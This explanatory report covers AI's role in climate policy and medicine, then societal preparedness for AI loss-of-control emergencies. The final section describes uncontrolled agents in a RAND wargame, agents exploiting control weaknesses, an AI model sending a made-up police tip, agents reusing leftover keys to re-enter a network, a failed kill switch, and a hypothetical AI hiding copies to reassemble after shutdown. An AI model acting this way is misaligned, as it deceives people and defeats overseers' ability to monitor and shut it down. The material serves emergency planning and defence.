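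AI also helps companies produce fossil fuels. According to Invezz's *IEA advarer om, at datacentre kan bruge mere strøm i 2030* (2025), a Danish report on the IEA's findings, the oil and gas industry uses AI in exploration and production, where it can reduce uncertainty about what lies underground before drilling. Stern and colleagues leave out the rebound effect and AI's use in industries with high emissions, though they argue that rebound effects can also be positive, for example if the energy saved goes to capturing carbon.

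### What is holding up the cuts

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concludes in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that the technologies for big emissions cuts are already available, so there is less reason to wait for AI to invent them. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025. That is nearly twice Stern and colleagues' highest estimate of what AI could save each year by 2035.

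The world will still need new technology later. The IEA calculated in 2023 that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies that were then only prototypes or demonstrations. AI could make a large difference to these, so there is good reason to use it in research, but that possibility doesn't justify delaying the construction of solar farms, which already work.

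Some of the obstacles are physical. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects around the world, including wind and solar farms, batteries and large users such as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026). A solar farm with better panels would still have to wait. The IEA thinks new rules and better use of existing grids could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects fairly soon. AI could help grid companies find spare capacity, but regulators would have to change the rules.

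Others are political. According to UNEP's 2026 report, greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 for warming to exceed 1.5°C by as little, and for as short a time, as is still possible. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that countries' latest pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15%. This calculation no longer includes a pledge from the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, under which countries make these pledges.

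### What ten years of waiting would cost

A delay matters because CO2 builds up in the atmosphere. Climate scientists estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes of it warms the world by about 0.45°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, slightly less than people emit now, ten years of emissions would add

10 × 40 × 0.45/1,000 = 0.18°C

UNEP similarly estimates that five years of emissions at the current level would total about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

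The whole 0.18°C is due to the delay, even though nobody could stop all emissions tomorrow. If the world waits ten years and then makes exactly the cuts it could have started now, the only difference is ten extra years of emissions at the full rate.

AI might make the later cuts faster. Suppose that without its help, emissions would fall to zero in a straight line over 30 years.

| Plan | CO2 emitted from now on (billion tonnes) | Added warming |
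|---|---|---|
| Start now and take 30 years | 600 | 0.27°C |
| Wait 10 years, then take 30 | 1,000 | 0.45°C |
| Wait 10 years, then take 10 with AI's help | 600 | 0.27°C |
| Start now, and cut three times as fast after 10 years with AI's help | 420 | 0.19°C |

To make up for the wait, AI would have to shorten a 30-year job to 10 years, and even then the world would be no better off than if it had started at once without AI. If AI is that helpful, starting now and using AI when it arrives leads to the least warming.

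A later invention that produced unlimited clean energy would stop further warming, but it would not undo the 0.18°C unless people also used it to take carbon out of the air. UNEP thinks the world already needs to remove about 320 billion tonnes this century to return to 1.5°C, and is not sure this is possible. The geographer Julia Pongratz, quoted in the German report *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), says that in a year new removal methods offset only 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. That is about 2 million tonnes. To remove ten years' emissions in 40 years, these methods would have to remove carbon more than 4,500 times as fast as they do now.

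AI might help engineers achieve some of that, but it could not bring back everything lost in the meantime. UNEP warns that every year above 1.5°C increases the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets and coral reefs.

### How a promised remedy can weaken action

People may also do less now because they expect a remedy later. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence, and most studies of it concern plans to remove carbon from the air or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

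McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace technological promises through 30 years of climate politics. Around the Rio summit in 1992, the promises included nuclear power and greater energy efficiency. By the Kyoto summit in 1997, governments were also hoping to capture carbon at power stations and bury it. Later they expected to burn plants for energy and bury that carbon too, and then to remove carbon from the air in other ways. McLaren and Markusson argue that these promises "enabled policy prevarication", while many of the expected emissions cuts never came. A historical study like this cannot show how much governments would have done without the promises, since they might have found another excuse for delay.

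Experiments have had mixed results. When researchers told 984 American adults about ways to remove carbon, some descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly weakened support for cutting emissions. But a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, found little or no effect in either direction. In another experiment, people playing a game paid more on average to cut emissions when they could also choose to cool the planet artificially.

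None of these experiments tested promises about AI. They also measured how ordinary people respond, and a promise might have more influence on a minister looking for a reason to postpone an unpopular tax. So there is reason to worry that talk of AI fixing the climate will delay action, but no direct evidence that it has.

Governments could guard against the danger anyway. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate legal requirements for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a promise of one cannot replace the other. A government could treat AI the same way, by setting its targets as if AI would contribute nothing and counting any savings only after they had happened.

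### Who pays and who bears the risk

People could not choose a climate policy from predictions alone, even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that two plans would cut emissions by the same amount. Plan A would cost 1 million people in coal-mining regions $100,000 each, or $100 billion in total. Plan B would cost 500 million taxpayers $300 each, or $150 billion in total. Someone who wants the lowest total cost will choose A, while someone who wants nobody to suffer a heavy loss will choose B, even though they agree on every prediction.

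Choosing which principle to apply is the political decision, even if an AI could then work out the answer. It is also a political decision how much India should cut its emissions compared with the United States, which has been burning fossil fuels on a large scale for longer, or which town should live next to a store of captured carbon. An AI trained on what people have written about fairness could propose a compromise, perhaps a good one, but the people who had to live with it would still want a chance to refuse.

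When an AI data centre needs a new power line, the data centre's owner could pay for it, or every household on the grid could pay a little more. The IEA says that the division of such costs is "ultimately up to policymakers". In an essay about data centres and the grid, Schmidt (2026) warned that if people believe a technology is "being built on their backs", the backlash is hard to reverse.

The best reply is that people have had decades to make these choices and have made them badly. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said countries had tried three times to keep their Paris Agreement promises and had landed "off target" each time. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. On this view, insisting that human institutions stay in charge means accepting more bad choices, and Schmidt was only being realistic.

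The record is poor, but countries have made some progress. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, forecasts were for 3°C to 3.5°C of warming. Total CO2 emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). In the same period, 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while still growing, up from 22 in the previous decade.

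The failure of human institutions also does not show that AI would succeed. Governments have had good scientific advice about climate change for decades, and a government that ignores its scientists can also ignore an AI. To prevent this, people would have to let AI make the decisions and give it the power to enforce them. If it then chose badly, voters might no longer be able to overrule it, which is the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

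The reply is stronger as an argument for using AI to make institutions work better. Researchers have used machine learning to compare about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and identify those that cut emissions most. AI could also help countries trust one another. Countries, like the companies racing to build AI, have less reason to restrain themselves if others can cheat. Satellites and AI can make some cheating, such as unreported methane leaks, much harder to hide. Governments would still have to agree on how to respond to a country that broke its promises.

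## Whether health can be left to AI

Medicine is a better test of delegation than climate policy, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer that doctors can learn later. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

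| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors solved only 22% of the hard cases without reference works, which they could otherwise consult, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

### Diagnosis in a simulation

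No patient took part in the study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. A doctor or an AI reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then settles on one diagnosis. A second AI has the full record and reveals only what the doctor or first AI asks for. It makes up a plausible result for any test ordered that the real doctors never ran. A third AI marks the diagnosis.

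MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One of them argues against the leading theory, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, the model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When it played the five doctors, it asked about hand sanitizer first and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

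Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the hard cases, although its tests cost about $3,000 more per case.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the first version of the test kept doctors from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. The new version allowed reference works, and the doctors still did much worse than the AI. But they worked alone, and none were the specialists a generalist would normally refer such a case to.

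More seriously, the test included no healthy people. The journal's cases all involved real disease, and the emergency patients were all ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, and a system that is excellent at hard cases can still raise many of them. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have something dangerous. An AI that catches both but wrongly flags 10% of the others would send about 100 healthy people for scans.

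### Diagnosis with real people

Some studies have tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one from Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital that used the records of real emergency patients. Using the records from when 76 of these patients first arrived, an older OpenAI model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, compared with 55% for a doctor.

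In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent reviewers rated its diagnoses about as good as the doctors', but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage in the comparison because they could examine the patients and read AMIE's notes.

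A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one. That is encouraging, but 100 is too few to rule out rare dangers. If AMIE did something dangerous in 3% of conversations, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no problem in 100. The clinic also excluded anyone who seemed to need emergency care.

Nobody supervises people who consult a chatbot at home. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

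Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people who didn't use them, and they were no better at deciding what to do. Many left out important symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. When two people described a possible bleed on the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

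The participants were acting out an illness, and the models date from 2024. But newer products still make serious mistakes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study, also based on written cases, in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could safely have managed at home.

A better-designed chatbot could fix part of the problem. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a Google system on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Across 517 cases, the system's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and the researchers relied on participants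 to report what their doctors eventually diagnosed.

Diagnosis can therefore be left to AI in the sense that AI often diagnoses correctly when it has the right information. The evidence that patients end up healthier is much weaker, because most of these studies did not measure what happened after the diagnosis.

### What happens to doctors

A compromise in which AI advises and a doctor decides does not always give the best result. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists in either case. In another study, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone was better than both groups. Doctors often find it hard to tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it.

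Doctors may also lose skills that they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

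Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after they began, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. If loss of skill explains the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients they examined without AI.

Other explanations are possible. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over the winter could have caused the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed. The medical AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*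 (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but did not clearly keep the improvement. The trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a modest effect.

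Loss of skill among doctors is a plausible but unproven danger. It matters most if hospitals expect doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital could check for it by switching the AI off on some days and comparing the results, which is how the Polish researchers noticed the drop.

### Prescribing in stages

In October 2026 Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and scan their faces with their phones, and the AI scores their acne from clear to severe. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* explains that the AI is not allowed to treat patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. For other patients, it can choose from eight creams and gels, or refer them to a doctor if it is unsure.

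What happens next depends on when she joined, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

- If she is among the first 100 patients, a physician must approve the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
- If she is among the next 400, the AI sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks only a sample.

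HealthDay says the sample is at least 10% of prescriptions each month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* says the checks are weekly. The AI moves from adviser to decision-maker starting with the 101st patient.

This arrangement is good at finding common mistakes. If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, the chance that at least one would turn up among the first 500 is

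1 − (199/200)<sup>500</sup> = 92%

For a mistake that affects one patient in 5,000, the chance of catching it is only about 10%, and later samples would miss most such cases. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same scheme would be much riskier for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

Nolla reports that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At that rate, the AI could disagree with doctors on up to 20 of the first 500 patients. Some of these disagreements might be harmless, because two dermatologists can also prefer different creams.

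An earlier Utah pilot shows that such a handover can provoke political opposition. In January the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians checked the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It urged the state to suspend the pilot, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

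The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI had to pass complicated cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists could always ask for one. Hooper Lundy adds that the reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before the pilot started, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews.

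The American Medical Association still objects. Its chief executive, John Whyte, thinks an AI that practises medicine alone must meet the same high standards as people, and doubts that it can. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) criticises staged pilots because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but continuous review would use up the time the pilot is meant to save doctors. A better safeguard is to make each reduction in oversight depend on results. Two other Utah pilots already need written approval from regulators before they can reduce oversight.

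### Choosing who gets care

Setting priorities among patients is different because, as with climate policy, perfect predictions would not settle the choice. Suppose two patients need a hospital's only intensive care bed. The bed would raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival from 50% to 70%, and if she survived she could expect to live another 50 years. It would raise a 70-year-old's chance from 20% to 70%, and he could expect another 12 years.

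| Patient | Extra chance of survival | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 20 points | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Aged 70 | 50 points | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |

A hospital that wants to save the most lives may give a bed to a different patient than one that wants to save the most years of life. Once a hospital has openly chosen one of these principles, an AI could apply it more consistently than tired staff would.

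But developers can choose a principle without noticing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the software rated them healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs quite accurately, so testing only its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

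### Outbreaks, new drugs and delivery

AI can also help protect whole populations. On December 31, 2019, software from the Canadian company BlueDot warned customers about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The city's health authority announced the outbreak the same day. Governments then had weeks to prepare for what became the Covid-19 pandemic, but many prepared poorly.

Prediction can fail too. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, but in the winter of 2012–13 it predicted about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the American health authorities recorded. Wearable devices may provide a better signal. Breda and colleagues found clear changes in Fitbit readings around the time people had influenza, although the diagnoses came from SymptomAI rather than laboratory tests.

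Drug discovery has produced more concrete results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a small, short trial of 71 patients in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A 2024 review found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Of the 10 tested in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only 4 had passed, about the usual rate.

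Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years depends on the speed of human trials as well as the speed of discovery. Trials of a new drug often take six years or longer, partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. The biological knowledge involved can also be misused.

Even a perfect drug has to reach people. A cheap and effective measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet measles killed an estimated 95,000 people in 2024, mostly young children. Preventing those deaths takes nurses, refrigerators, roads, money and parents who trust the person giving the vaccine. AI can help plan a vaccination campaign, but it cannot replace most of these.

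### The health professions' warnings

The World Health Organization (WHO) supports the use of AI in health, but its 2021 guidance says that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also warns governments not to overestimate AI at the expense of the basic investments needed for universal health care. Read strictly, the principle of human control rules out the later stages of Utah's pilot. A looser reading would allow them, since physicians approved the list of drugs and the state can end the experiment.

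Some health professionals think AI threatens health on a much larger scale. In 2023 Frederik Federspiel and colleagues argued in *BMJ Global Health* that AI could harm people by making it easier to manipulate and monitor them, by making weapons deadlier, and by taking their jobs, since unemployment is bad for health. They added that an AI able to improve itself could threaten human existence, and called for a halt to its development until effective regulation was in place. They modeled their appeal on doctors' campaign to warn the public about nuclear war.

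An editorial in *Nature* the following month made the opposite complaint about such warnings in general, that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already does. That is a weak reply to Federspiel and colleagues, because much of their article is about weapons, surveillance and unemployment. Bender's question about expertise is harder for them to answer. Doctors know a lot about what war and unemployment do to people, but their training gives them no special insight into whether self-improving AI would escape control.

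Their argument also has little bearing on whether AI should read scans. A government could ban self-improving AI and still let hospitals use today's models, because neither MAI-DxO nor Nolla's app needs to improve itself.

### Where there is no doctor

Refusing AI also does harm, mainly to people who cannot see a doctor. The WHO expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Even in Utah, Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist is 61 days and 11 counties have none. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said the state was interested because of the shortage of workers, long waits and high prices, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

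Suppose 1,000 people catch an infection that kills 50 of them without treatment. A doctor would save 45 of the 50. An AI would save 35 but also cause 5 deaths by recommending the wrong drug.

| Who provides the care | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 |
| AI | 20 |
| Doctor | 5 |

With these invented numbers, the same AI saves 30 lives in a village without a doctor and leads to 15 more deaths in a town where it replaces one. Banning it everywhere until it matched a doctor would prevent the 15 deaths in the town, but the 30 people it would have saved in the village would die.

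AI has to be compared with what people would actually do without it, since they would rarely do nothing. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who used a search engine or their own judgement did at least as well as people who used a chatbot. An AI that correctly identifies an infection also helps little if the nearest pharmacy has no antibiotics.

AI may do more good by advising existing health workers. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health reported on a study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose AI software warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than colleagues without the software. The study did not find a clear difference in how many patients got better, and OpenAI was testing its own product. The clinics still needed clinicians, and a government that trained fewer of them because of the software would be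 making the mistake the WHO warned about.

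## How a society can prepare for an AI emergency

Societal adaptation limits the harm from AI without restricting the AI itself. For example, a clinic that keeps its clinicians can go on treating patients when its AI fails. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect society to need more adaptation as AI gets cheaper to build and governments find it harder to watch everyone who builds it. In 2020, training the language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block useful work, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses can't help a medical student learn about them.

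### From capability to damage

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to more users, and someone uses it dangerously, which causes an initial harm and, later, wider damage. Rules for developers affect the development and spread of a capability, while adaptation deals with the later steps.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing, personalised emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can avoid some of these attacks by keeping staff names and addresses off its website. If the emails arrive anyway, it can defend itself by training staff to recognise them and requiring a second person's approval to open secret files. If the criminal still steals some plans and sells them to a foreign government, the company can remedy part of the damage if it has planted false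 documents among the real ones.

The same approach works when nobody intends harm. In Bernardi and colleagues' example of loss of control, institutions rely on AI for more and more decisions because it seems cheaper or better than people.

| Stage | What happens | What society could do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI takes over decisions in companies, governments and armies | Avoid: limit automation in high-stakes roles until the AI has proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new drugs |
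| Initial harm | AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and nobody can oversee them effectively | Defend: require human approval for some decisions, audit others, and protect whistleblowers |
| Wider damage | Bad decisions, and possibly a catastrophic loss of control over society | Remedy: remove harmful AI from powerful positions, and share reports of failures |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim they would work. The remedy looks weakest because it requires an agency that still has the power to remove the AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, that agency may itself depend on AI.

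To adapt, society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. A water company might learn that new AI models can find flaws in its pump controls. It could weigh replacing the controls against adding hand-operated valves, install the valves, and then hold a drill to test whether staff can run the plant with them. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at repeating these steps. The difficulty is doing this quickly. Societies took decades, for example, to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

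### Who would notice

In 2025 the research organisation RAND tested how the US government might handle a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

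The players first asked who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and wrongly blaming China might have started a war with the country whose help they needed most.

The AI's developer may be the only one with the records to answer that question. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), points out that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and perhaps nobody is monitoring a model that anyone can download. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did but could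 not tell whose agents were responsible.

American agencies have since tried to improve detection inside AI companies. On October 16, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also recommend "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits, such as a fake password that sets off an alarm when anyone uses it. They advise companies to keep agents away from the monitoring records and to have people test the monitors by attacking them.

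These practices are mainly for the organisations running the agents. An executive at the security company Mitiga objects that they neglect the victims, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The executive counts roughly 30 incidents that leading AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. One Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A security company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but delays this long would make most emergency plans useless.

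The agencies' definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, because such actions count as instructed. That exclusion makes sense for studying how agents behave, but a hospital whose computers have stopped working needs help whether or not an attacker tricked the agent.

### Who would declare an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that vague definitions will lead to false alarms. They distinguish three categories. "Deviations" are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. An emergency plan is most useful for the bounded kind.

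Some laws now require developers to tell the government about serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a company could meet New York's deadline and still report an attack after it had ended.

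Once officials know about an incident, they have to decide whether stopping it is worth the disruption. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes that the threshold for a measure should depend on how much damage the measure itself would do. Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent damage *D* if the threat is real, and officials think the chance that it is real is *p*. Counting only money, they should shut the systems down if

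*p* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*D*

If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and a shutdown would cost $20 billion, officials should order the shutdown once they think the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If good backup systems cut the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they know that people can live through it.

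### Who could order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them may be enough. He suggests automatic circuit breakers, like those that shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe range. An AI that resists control will adapt, so people have to decide on each step and keep it in force until they are sure it has worked.

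| Class | Against an AI that resists control | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate the system and monitor it more closely | Automatic kill switches |
| 1 | Shut down networks and deny the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries |

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent threat of human disempowerment and require approval from the highest political level.

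RAND's players doubted that the US government could manage even much less than that. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own many of the machines, and some machines come from abroad. The players thought the country had not done the planning needed to find compromised systems and switch them off. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, because an AI that had taken over the software might disable any other kind.

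The position is clearer within an AI company, where the agencies' practices call for automatically shutting down the agents involved and pausing similar ones. But even a company may struggle to stop an agent with access to many connected services. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop said that cutting off one computer might not be enough, and discussed withdrawing the agent's permissions as well, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause its tests after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

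Speed is the best argument for automatic shutdowns. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. But an automatic system can also react to a false alarm. That is tolerable if it stops one data centre for an hour, but it could kill people if it cuts off a country's electricity, so Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2.

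### Speaking to the public and running services without AI

Two of RAND's four groups discussed what to tell the public. They agreed that the government needed a message ready but not on what it should ask people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI might use. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised phone and internet networks, so the government might be unable to reach people or its own allies by the usual means. A plan therefore has to specify who will speak and how they will reach people if those networks fail, which may mean relying on local officials with radios.

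All four groups wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their work, though. He also worries about supplies of medicine, and above all about electricity, because so much else depends on it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

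A backup also needs people who can use it. If AI has run a water plant for ten years, manual valves will help only if somebody still knows which ones to turn. Regular practice without the AI would preserve that knowledge and test whether the backup works.

### Switching things back on

Restarting too early could undo what the shutdown achieved. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects reports that the emergency is easing, it reassembles the pieces. This is speculative, but OpenAI's agents have already used leftover keys to get back into its network.

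NIST, the NSA and CISA advise companies to rebuild their systems from copies they have checked, and to confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. A company can also replay the incident to see whether its new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the company must take care that its repairs do not teach the model to hide bad behaviour better.

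### Plans outside the United States

Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. Guidelines from September 2025 tell companies that offer generative AI how to handle four levels of incident. The guidelines follow the four phases that Chinese law sets for any emergency: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. But most of China's AI rules still deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

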